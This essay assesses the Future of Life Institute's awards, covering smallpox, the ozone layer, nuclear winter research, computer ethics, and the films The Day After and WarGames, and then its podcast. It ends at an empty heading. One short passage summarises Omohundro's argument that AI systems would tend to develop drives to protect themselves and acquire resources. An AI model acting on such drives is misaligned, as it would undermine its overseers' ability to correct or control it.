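The 2020 award went to Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege for their part in eradicating smallpox. In 1958 Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO). The Assembly adopted the plan a year later. The head of the WHO had suggested a similar campaign in 1953 without success, but Zhdanov could also offer the backing of a large state and a great deal of donated vaccine, which the earlier proposal lacked.

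Foege, an American doctor, contributed a method for stopping outbreaks without vaccinating everybody. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, he did not have enough vaccine for the whole population, so he and his colleagues asked missionaries with two-way radios which villages had cases. They vaccinated people around each case and in the places where the disease was likely to spread next. The outbreak ended although much of the population remained unvaccinated. Health workers later used the same approach in India, which had too many people for mass vaccination to reach them all.

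The smallpox award has the firmest link of any between the work and the benefit. The last natural case was in 1977, and a commission certified eradication two years later. But FLI's figure of 200 million lives saved looks high. It implies nearly five million deaths a year between 1979 and 2020, while the WHO estimated about two million for 1967. Population growth would have pushed deaths up, but countries would also have kept vaccinating.

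Dividing the credit is harder, because Donald Henderson directed the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967 and a huge number of vaccinators carried it out. FLI partly acknowledged this by calling Zhdanov and Foege "two of the heroes".

### The ozone layer

In 2021 FLI honoured three people for their contributions to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. In 1985 Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, proposed that reactions on icy clouds were releasing chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Measurements from expeditions she led to Antarctica supported this. Stephen Andersen, at the US Environmental Protection Agency, worked with companies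 to find replacements, and later co-chaired the panel that advised the treaty's members on which uses of the chemicals they could give up.

Scientists and governments were already concerned about the ozone layer before Farman's paper reported the hole. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments had agreed on a framework convention two months before the paper appeared. When diplomats signed the Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. The first version only required countries to halve their use of CFCs. The findings about Antarctica probably had more influence in 1990, when the members agreed to a complete phase-out. Andersen's work also helped, because governments are much more willing to ban something if industry can manage without it.

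FLI wrote that the winners helped to avert a catastrophe that "could have ended agriculture worldwide". In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That would have badly damaged crops, but ending all farming is a stronger claim. The team also assumed that nobody would have acted without the treaty.

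Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, has said the award's stories show that "a single individual can change the course of human history". The ozone story supports a less romantic and probably more useful lesson, that such change takes many people. One person measured the problem, another explained it and a third made the remedy practical, and all three depended on diplomats and earlier research.

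### Nuclear winter in the 1980s

The 2022 award was the largest. FLI honoured eight people for discovering and popularising nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would cool the planet and ruin harvests. Each received $50,000 and a plaque, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AOS Alum Alan Robock Receives the 2022 Future of Life Award* (2022), so the prizes totalled $400,000.

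The theory depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years, absorbing sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Crops could therefore fail in countries that took no part in the war.

Jeannie Peterson, an editor at the environmental journal Ambio, started the research by commissioning papers on the effects of a nuclear war. Paul Crutzen and John Birks wrote the most important one, which appeared in 1982. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) credits them with explaining how firestorms would carry soot into the stratosphere, where it would block the sun, but some of that explanation came from a later paper. Crutzen and Birks wrote about smoke that burning forests would release into the lower atmosphere, and did not say whether it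 would cool or warm the surface.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues argued in the journal Science in 1983 that burning cities would produce even more smoke and that the soot would reach the stratosphere. In many of their simulated wars, temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the moderating effect of the oceans. Georgiy Stenchikov and Vladimir Aleksandrov in Moscow then used a three-dimensional model and also found severe cooling. FLI treats this as confirmation, which is only partly right because the Soviet model could test how a given amount of smoke would affect the climate, but not whether a war would produce that much.

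Better models soon reduced the most extreme predictions. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a history of the dispute for the magazine Arms Control Today, Ross (2025) writes that the large studies of the 1980s still supported the basic finding of catastrophic cooling. He traces much of the opposition to the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, above all to Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" and argued that too much was unknown to be sure of the effect.

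This division by employer mostly holds, but there are exceptions. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider worked at a civilian research centre, and in 1986 they concluded that the cooling would be closer to a "nuclear fall". In 1991 Sagan warned publicly that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and the effects were regional. This didn't refute nuclear winter, because oil wells do not burn like cities, but it did show how much the effect on climate depends on the height of the smoke.

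### Nuclear winter in 2025 and 2026

Scientists still disagree mostly about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. If it were a lot, nearly all the published models would produce substantial global cooling. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, from the global catastrophe blog Existential Crunch, summarises the newer climate work, which finds that the cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two or three years after the war. In 2018, however, a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise high enough to matter. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, both winners of the 2022 award, objected that the district in the simulation contained far less to burn than a dense city.

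The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee ran no models and mostly declined to choose between the camps. It found large uncertainties at every step, from the choice of targets to the reaction of food markets, and judged fires and emissions to be among the least understood. Nobody knows well enough how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain.

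The committee also thought that many earlier studies had made unrealistic assumptions about nuclear war. Some assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. Others assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one detonation. However, since 2007, several of the scientists FLI honoured have found that even a regional war could cause serious cooling.

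FLI presented the science with too much confidence in 2022. *FLI August 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) listed among "the facts" that a full-scale nuclear war would cause a famine killing five billion people. That number came from a study in *Nature Food*, whose authors included Robock and Toon, and it depends on a long chain of models that begins with an assumed quantity of soot. The estimate may be about right, but the newsletter did not mention that the quantity of soot was in dispute.

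After the award, FLI announced grants for research on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. Possible topics included fuel loads and urban fires, areas of uncertainty that the National Academies singled out three years later.

Ross goes further than the National Academies and sides with the university scientists. He argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that allows for striking first, which makes less sense if the smoke would starve the attacker too. He also faults the laboratories' scientists for not collaborating with their civilian colleagues. His account of the incentives is plausible, but incentives are not evidence of how high smoke rises. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also have an interest in the answer, as he partly acknowledges when he writes that neither side was politically neutral.

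The next large assessment will come from the United Nations (UN), whose General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The last comparable UN study appeared in 1988, and the new panel has 21 members, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. One member is Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Ross had singled him out for criticism, so the doubters will be represented on the panel. The panel's chair said in April 2026 that it would publish in 2027, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

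### Whether nuclear winter reduced the arsenals

FLI claims that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both credited nuclear winter with helping to end the nuclear arms race. It gives no source, and the evidence is much better for Gorbachev. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was speaking more than a decade after the events, and his account of his motives was flattering, but he had no obvious reason to invent the climate modellers' influence. Ross also writes that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did.

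Reagan knew about the theory. In a 1985 interview with The New York Times, he compared it to the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption in the 19th century. The comparison may suggest some concern, but it is far from showing that the theory changed his policy. His administration was building up its nuclear forces at the time.

When FLI announced the award, Tegmark said the latest research had confirmed that Reagan was right to say "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used that sentence in a radio address in April 1982, before Crutzen and Birks published their paper, so he evidently reached this conclusion without the research on nuclear winter.

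The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range weapons in 1991. Many other things may have led to these agreements, including the weak Soviet economy, Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and the peace movement. FLI itself gave its 2023 award to the makers of two films for reducing the risk of nuclear war. Research on nuclear winter probably gave Gorbachev one more reason to do what he already wanted to do. This is a real contribution, but nobody has shown that the treaties would have looked different without it.

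The 2022 winners' approach is the closest to FLI's own. They found a danger that nobody had yet experienced, told the public about it and hoped that leaders would respond, much as FLI does with AI.

### Computer ethics and AI safety

FLI gave the 2024 award to three scholars who had thought early about the ethics and safety of computers. One was James Moor, a Dartmouth philosopher who died before he could receive it. In his 1985 article "What Is Computer Ethics?", he argued that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do almost any task made up of logical steps. Computers therefore let people do things that no rules yet cover, and he called these gaps "policy vacuums".

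Batya Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington, founded value sensitive design, a method in which designers ask whom a system will affect and what those people care about before deciding how it works. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Much of the later argument about uncontrollable AI starts from this idea.

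The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) credits the three with providing the vocabulary and frameworks for today's debates. That is fair, since other researchers use their terms. But the award requires much more, that the winners made today "dramatically better". No disaster averted by their work corresponds to Petrov's false alarm or to smallpox. FLI considers current AI development reckless, so on its own view the ideas have not yet had the effect that would justify the prize.

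Omohundro was also close to the people giving the award. He and Tegmark had argued in a joint 2023 paper that mathematically proven safety was the only path to controllable AGI. He may well have deserved the prize anyway, but an outside jury would have made the choice easier to defend.

### How unsung the winners were

FLI calls the winners "unsung heroes", though its formal rule is only about recognition at the time. The difference matters for the best-known winners.

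- **Carl Sagan** fails under either description. By 1983 he had won a Pulitzer Prize and presented *Cosmos*, one of the most popular science series ever shown on television. His fame was what allowed him to bring nuclear winter to a mass audience.
- **Paul Crutzen** shared a Nobel Prize in 1995, for his work on ozone. It came 13 years after the paper with Birks, so he arguably meets the formal rule, but few scientists are less unsung than a Nobel laureate.
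- **Susan Solomon** was a young researcher when she worked out the chemistry of the ozone hole, and the public hardly knew her. She later received the US National Medal of Science and the Crafoord Prize, among the highest honours in her field. She also passes on timing alone.

The label better suits Zhdanov, Andersen and Peterson. Few people outside their fields had heard of them, and editors rarely win prizes for commissioning the right paper. Finding people like these is FLI's most original work. In 2024 it said the award was for people who "have not been sufficiently recognized", which could describe almost anyone.

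FLI honoured three of the 1983 paper's five authors, leaving out Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. It also left out Aleksandrov, who disappeared in Madrid in 1985.

### Publicity and the missing awards

FLI presented the 2022 award at an arts centre in Brooklyn on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The evening included a panel on how to communicate the science, with Ann Druyan, who is Sagan's widow and co-wrote *Cosmos*. Several winners' universities posted the news, including KAUST (*Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award*, 2022) and UCLA (*Future of Life Institute honors Richard Turco and other ‘nuclear winter’ pioneers*). Nuclear winter was in the national press that month, but the coverage Jones listed, in Sky News, The Sun and elsewhere, was about the Nature Food study, not the award.

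In 2024 the winners appeared on StarTalk, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's popular science podcast. Their appearance probably reached many more people than the private ceremony in San Francisco, though FLI has published no audience figure for the podcast appearance. Moor's old department reprinted FLI's press release in full. All of this is evidence of reach, the first of the five steps, and much of it comes from institutions congratulating their own people.

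The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 24 laureates through 2024, which would make $1.2 million in prizes if each received the full sum. Yet its *Our work* still refers to "18 unsung heroes". The total rose from 16 after 2022 to 21 after 2023, so FLI may have counted the two films recognized in 2023 instead of the five people behind them.

The same overview describes the award as annual, but in August 2026 FLI's list ended with 2024. FLI had announced that year's winners in its December 2024 newsletter. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reported the results of a creative contest but did not mention an award. The headline summaries of its 2026 newsletters do not mention one either, and by early December the award was not among the recent projects on its home page. FLI appears to have skipped 2025 and has given no public reason. It could still give a 2026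 award, since the last ceremony took place on 8 December.

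## The 2023 award to the makers of The Day After and WarGames

The 2023 award is the most relevant to FLI's own outreach. Earlier winners had stayed calm on duty, done research, advised governments or fought a disease. In 2023 FLI chose five people who had made films, for "reducing the risk of nuclear war through the power of storytelling", according to its list of awards. If the films did reduce that risk, they are a good precedent for FLI's own videos and contests.

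Walter Parkes and Lawrence Lasker wrote *WarGames*, a thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. It opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. The other three winners made *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. ABC executive Brandon Stoddard had the idea, Edward Hume wrote the script and Nicholas Meyer directed.

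FLI announced the award on 13 November 2023, a week before the 40th anniversary of the broadcast of *The Day After*. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) credits *WarGames* with prompting President Reagan to issue the first presidential directive on computer security. It also claims that *The Day After* changed his views on nuclear weapons, and that he signed the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as a result. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in that treaty to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles.

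FLI called its video about the winners "How two films saved the world from nuclear war". According to a summary posted by Salisbury CND (2023), a British peace group, FLI's Emilia Javorsky repeated the claim about the treaty in an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published an issue on doomsday films, with essays on whether they have raised awareness or inspired activism, so its staff apparently still regard the wider question of such films' influence as open.

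### The broadcast of The Day After

According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of *The Day After* and its reception, Stoddard got the idea for the film from *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Jimmy Carter was president then, but by the time ABC finished the film, it had become part of an argument about Reagan, whose officials had been telling the public that people could survive a nuclear war. One of them, Thomas Jones, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and earth, and said everyone would survive if there were enough shovels. In the film, missiles destroy Kansas City, and many survivors of the blasts die slowly of radiation sickness in and around the university town of Lawrence.

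ABC and the film-makers called *The Day After* apolitical. They turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, and they cut a reference to American missiles in Europe. But Hume had relied entirely on books and reports that favoured disarmament or stressed the destruction, and Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

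*The Day After* aired on Sunday 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched, by the usual estimate, making it the most popular television film ever shown. It reached 46% of all American homes with a television, and 62% of the homes where a set was on. The film's makers are therefore odd choices for a prize that requires winners to have received "little recognition" at the time.

Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change opinion. The freeze movement, which wanted the two superpowers to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, got advance copies and sent local groups kits for viewing parties. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one campaigner told The New York Times. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives feared the film's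 influence, and William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

### What researchers found in the audience

*The Day After* did not cause the predicted hysteria. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or defence, or start a new campaign against nuclear weapons. The one change that surprised them was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

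The White House had planned for something like this. Two days earlier, Reagan had written in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC as soon as the film ended. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, said that preventing it was the whole purpose of the American deterrent, and added that the administration wanted fewer weapons. Some people who answered the later calls had probably just watched Shultz, so the rally may have been partly a response to him.

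A survey conducted in one evening cannot detect slower changes. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people in their homes two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They compared viewers with non-viewers and asked about fear, importance and personal action. The opinion polls had mostly ignored these topics and asked about government policy.

They found that nuclear war had become more salient. People thought they were less likely to survive such a war, had less wish to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. That combination is a little strange, though frightened people may well want to do something without expecting it to work. People were also only reporting their intentions, and Crossen and colleagues,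 who looked at what people did, found no new movement.

Many of the changes appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity and controversy around the film, which is plausible, since the press had covered little else about nuclear weapons as intensively for weeks. But the comparison cannot fully separate the film's effect from that of other alarming news, such as the Soviet walkout from the missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. People also chose whether to watch, so the viewers may have been more receptive to begin with.

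The polls on policy mostly match the findings of Crossen and colleagues. Overpeck cites one by George Washington University, in which support for a freeze was the same after the film as before. That poll was probably part of Crossen's research, because William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, taught there. Time magazine reported another poll in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and fewer thought a war was likely.

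There are at least two good explanations for why opinion barely moved. One is that few people were left to persuade, since as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in some polls by 1982. About as many suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat, and a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas gave them no reason to trust the Soviets more. The other is that people interpreted the film to fit the politics they already had. A television news programme interviewed two families with opposing views on disarmament, the Levys and the Bartons. Gene Levy called the film propaganda, while the Bartons thought it a slap in the face for the complacent. Neither family could point to a scene that supported or contradicted its position.

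The film may also have come slightly late. Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time of the broadcast, according to survey data that Powell examined in a University of Chicago master's thesis.

Overpeck still counts the film as a kind of success because it "motivated popular action, if not political change". For instance, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. But he accepts that the freeze movement already existed and used the film for its own ends. Judged by the five steps from audience to policy, *The Day After* reached an enormous audience, probably made nuclear war more salient and changed attitudes very little. The gloom that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded also fits FLI's 2022 warning that vivid pictures of disaster need some hope to go with them.

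### What Reagan took from the film

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". This is unusually direct evidence that a film affected a head of state.

In the same entry, he concluded that the United States must do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and make sure a nuclear war never happened. A strong deterrent was already his policy, so the entry is not evidence that he changed his mind. He also wrote that he could not tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes", whom he evidently still saw as the other side.

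FLI relies on Reagan's memoir, *An American Life*, but Overpeck read the same book and found that the film had no immediate effect on foreign policy. In Overpeck's summary, Reagan repeated the reaction from his diary and recalled that the film had shown him a nuclear war was unwinnable. When he learned that some officers in both countries thought otherwise, he ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan to shoot down missiles in flight. He also kept insisting on sending new Pershing II and Tomahawk missiles to Europe. Reagan had already said in his 1982 radio address that a nuclear war could not be won.

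### Other causes of the INF Treaty

Four years passed between the broadcast and the treaty, and at least four other explanations have as good a claim as the film.

Reagan's own earlier views are the simplest. He had proposed abolishing this class of missile in November 1981, when the film was still in development, and he announced SDI in March 1983, before either film came out. Paul Lettow argued in a 2006 book that Reagan sincerely wanted to get rid of all nuclear weapons. The defence website War on the Rocks published an essay by a writer who at first doubted this but came to accept it after 20 years of reading the records. Unlike the 1981 proposal, some of the quotations in the essay date from after October 1983, when Reagan had seen the film, so they cannot show what he thought before.

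The NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed the Kremlin in November 1983. Reagan later read intelligence reports about the Soviet fear of an attack and concluded that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet the Soviet leaders to find out, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how serious the scare had been, but it was Reagan's reaction that affected his diplomacy.

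In the 18 November diary entry in which he dismissed the film as propaganda, he also wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. That same day he attended a briefing on American plans for a nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". The film may have made him more inclined to find it sobering. But that week he described the film as a public relations problem, and he seems to have been troubled instead by Soviet fear and the real war plan.

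FLI also told the story of Able Archer in the newsletter that announced the award, *Save the EU AI Act* (2023), but as a separate lesson about the dangers of automated decisions. It did not mention that the scare might explain the change it attributed to the film.

The freeze movement also began before the film aired. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and churches and celebrities had joined the movement by then. Politicians who felt pressure to negotiate had felt it for well over a year before ABC showed the film.

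Finally, the treaty required Soviet agreement. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary to Reagan, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that Reagan had wanted to work with a Soviet leader from the start, but "they kept dying" on him. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the treaty followed within three years. It abolished, among other weapons, the Pershing II missiles that Reagan had kept sending to Europe after he saw the film. Reagan believed those missiles would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table. If he was right, the missiles did more to bring about the treaty than the film did.

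FLI's explanation has shifted as well. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2022) wrote that scientific agreement on nuclear winter "helped persuade" Reagan and Gorbachev to reduce their arsenals. That wording is reasonable, and both nuclear winter and the film could have had an influence. In FLI's 2023 account, the film changed Reagan's mind and led him to sign, which leaves little room for nuclear winter, Gorbachev or any other cause. There is no good evidence for this stronger claim, though *The Day After* probably deepened a dread that Reagan already felt, and that may have mattered a little.

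### From WarGames to a presidential directive

The case for *WarGames* is much better. The Reagans were friends of Lasker's parents and came to dinner parties at their Hollywood home, where the young Lasker served hors d'oeuvres. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and signalled that he would call her. The next day he rang her office and arranged a screening at Camp David. This is Lasker's own account, in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*.

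Weinberg was with the Reagans when they watched the film on 4 June 1983. He remembered that everyone fell quiet at the end, until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to a scene in which the hero gets a payphone to work with the ring from a drinks can. Reagan wrote in his diary about two rides, a thunderstorm and a barbecue that weekend, but did not mention the film.

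According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan retold the film's plot to advisers and members of Congress at the White House on 8 June. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan based this account on interviews and on documents in Reagan's presidential library. Weinberg separately recalled that Reagan had brought up the film with a group of congressmen, which supports the first half of the story, but the report of Vessey's answer relies on Kaplan.

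Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence. He had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so he already knew the answer. According to Kaplan, the question led to memos, studies and meetings that ended 15 months later with a directive called NSDD-145. FLI gives the interval as 18 months, but Reagan signed the directive on 17 September 1984.

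Government papers confirm some of this. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft of the directive and a covering note from 7 September 1983. Ken de Graffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had by then set up a working group. It first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question, which fits Kaplan's account well.

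The note, however, gives the group's purpose as rewriting a 1977 directive on the protection of telecommunications. It contains nothing about a film or a question from the president. It does describe the inclusion of computers as a significant change of scope, which is what one would expect if Reagan's question had mattered. But the NSA, which had prepared the draft, may have wanted the change anyway, since it would give the agency a bigger role.

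The government had been working on related problems for years. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has described a 1976 presidential directive on protecting public telecommunications. The federation's *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications* reports that Reagan signed another secret order in November 1983 because foreign spies could listen in on senior officials in Washington. His question about *WarGames* probably sped up a revision that would have come eventually, and perhaps widened it. The claim that the question led to the working group still depends on Kaplan's account, because the CIA note does not connect them.

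In the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), Reagan warned that outsiders could easily break into telecommunications and computer systems. He set up a steering group of senior officials and put the NSA's director in charge of carrying out the policy, which included advising private companies. This alarmed Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, who did not want an agency that spied on foreigners to oversee Americans' computers. Congress passed his bill to take that power away from the NSA.

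*WarGames* also influenced policy through Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress watched clips from it at committee hearings in 1984 while they considered the first federal laws against hacking. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law against hacking.

All this supports FLI's claim about computer security. But the award was for reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the evidence does not show that the film did this. The published text of NSDD-145 does not mention nuclear weapons, although censors removed at least one paragraph. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, says the film led to weapons systems being taken offline and more people being put in charge of them, but he offers no evidence. General James Hartinger, who ran the air defence headquarters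 that appears in the film, liked the writers' message because he already agreed with it. When he met them during their research, he was already resisting pressure to take people out of the decision.

### A hundred million viewers or one

The two films show two ways a story might affect policy: by reaching a mass audience or by reaching one powerful person. ABC showed *The Day After* to perhaps 100 million people, and researchers found little change in what those people wanted the government to do. The best-documented effect of *WarGames* came through President Reagan, who saw it privately the day after it opened, and did not depend on the film's success at the box office.

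It helped that Reagan came away with a narrow question that an officer could answer in a week, and that the NSA had a remedy to offer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had been warning the Defense Department about computer break-ins for years, with little result. He also advised the writers of *WarGames*. Bankston pointed out that Ware's warning finally reached the Pentagon through Hollywood and the president. David Kirby, who studies the role of scientists in film-making, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He found that scientists often advise on films because they hope a frightening story will win support for their cause, as the virologist Ian Lipkin did with the pandemic film *Contagion*.

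*The Day After* raised no such question. Reagan said two days after the broadcast that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Almost everybody agreed that a nuclear war would be horrible, but they disagreed about whether a freeze or a stronger arsenal was more likely to prevent one. The film did not address that disagreement, so each side could keep its own view.

Reagan's response to *WarGames* is weak evidence that campaigners should look for a receptive leader instead of trying to persuade the public. He watched hundreds of films at Camp David, and in his 2018 article Weinberg named *WarGames* as the only one he ever knew to have affected the president's thinking. (This counts slightly against *The Day After* too, although Weinberg may not have been there when Reagan played the tape.) Even then, Weinberg said it had reinforced Reagan's views and not changed them. One film in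 several hundred is a poor rate of success, and Reagan was a former actor who took films more seriously than most politicians do. People also remember *WarGames* because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the films that presidents watched and forgot.

The two routes can also combine. The administration might have ignored a small film about Kansas, but half the country was about to watch this one, so Shultz went on television to say that his government wanted fewer nuclear weapons. A big audience can make officials respond even if viewers have not changed their minds. Here, officials used the film to argue for their own policy.

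FLI tries to reach powerful viewers as well as large audiences. Two days after it announced the award, it showed *Artificial Escalation*, its own short film about AI in nuclear command, at the US Capitol. The guests, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, had already introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. They did not need persuading, but the event may have helped them publicise the bill.

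### Network television and online video

A film-maker today would struggle to reach the audience that ABC had in 1983. Three networks dominated American television then, so viewers on a Sunday evening had few alternatives, and many of them had no particular interest in nuclear war. Meyer said he wanted to reach "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun*", a gentle comedy series from the 1960s. Online, people now choose from millions of videos, often guided by software that recommends more of what they like, so a film about extinction will tend to attract viewers who already worry about it.

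The audience of 1983 also watched at the same time, so newspapers could prepare the public for weeks and people could argue about the ending at work the next morning. If Schofield and Pavelchak were right that publicity affected even those who missed the film, this shared occasion accounted for some of the film's effect. A video watched over several years in many countries will rarely create such an occasion. FLI's figure of over 100 million views for *Slaughterbots* counts plays across several channels since 2017, while ABC's similar figure is an estimate of how many Americans watched on a single night.

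Online video does have advantages for a campaigner. ABC had to worry about advertisers, and reportedly sold 30-second slots for less than the $135,000 it had first asked. It also refused to sell time to the 800-NUCLEAR Project, an antinuclear group, during the film or for 48 hours afterwards, so the group could not advertise to viewers when they were most likely to act. FLI can put a link to a petition under a video. It can also email the video to any official with an address, while Lasker needed a childhood connection to the First Lady. Persuading the official to watch it may be no easier than it was in 1983, though.

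The biggest advantage of online video may be for researchers, who can randomly show people either the video or an unrelated one, then ask both groups the same questions a month later. This wasn't possible with *The Day After*, because nobody could control which Americans watched it, and weeks of publicity meant the film had affected almost everyone in some way.

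## The Future of Life Institute Podcast

FLI started its interview podcast in 2015, two years before it gave the first Future of Life Award. A typical episode is a conversation of an hour or more with someone who works on AI or another large risk. Hardly anyone comes across a 90-minute discussion of AI policy by accident, as people could with the television film *The Day After*, so the podcast's influence depends on who looks for it.

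### Hosts and series

Ariel Conn hosted the show in its early years. Lucas Perry began his own series in 2018 and later became the main host, and Gus Docker took over in 2022. Docker studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen and takes part in Effective Altruism Denmark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker*. As a guest on another show, he predicted a big improvement in mental health and looked forward to technologies for exploring new kinds of experience, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gus Docker*.

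The Future of Life Institute lists three limited series. Perry's AI Alignment Podcast ran for 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and the series examined it from the perspective of many fields. Conn's *Not Cool*, about climate change, ran for 27 episodes over three months in 2019. *Imagine A World* followed in 2023, with eight episodes about entries to the worldbuilding contest.

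FLI made *Not Cool* because the news about climate change kept getting worse while the reported solutions stayed vague, according to the notes to its trailer, *Not Cool Prologue*. The notes add that people can reduce their own carbon footprint without an advanced science degree or a senior government job, but that this is not true of the threats from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. This is an awkward admission for FLI, because listeners who become convinced about AI may have nothing to do next. FLI has since suggested contacting lawmakers, and linked to tools for doing so in the notes to a February 2026 episode. In that episode, Docker interviewed Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and wants a global ban on superintelligence.

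### Fewer and longer episodes

Play Podcasts, a directory that tracks the feed of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) show, counted 269 episodes by 12 June 2026, or about 310 hours of audio. The busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes, about half of them from *Not Cool*. FLI released about 42 in 2023 and 24 in 2024. In 2026 it had released 15 by 12 June, roughly one every ten days, although on the show's website it still promises a conversation "each week".

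The podcast's output fell less than its episode count because episodes got longer. In late 2022 Docker often split one long interview into two or three parts, and his interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, ran over three weeks. Episodes from that period averaged about 52 minutes. By 2024 the average was nearly an hour and a half, and one conversation about recent AI progress lasted three hours and 20 minutes.

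### From nuclear war to family life

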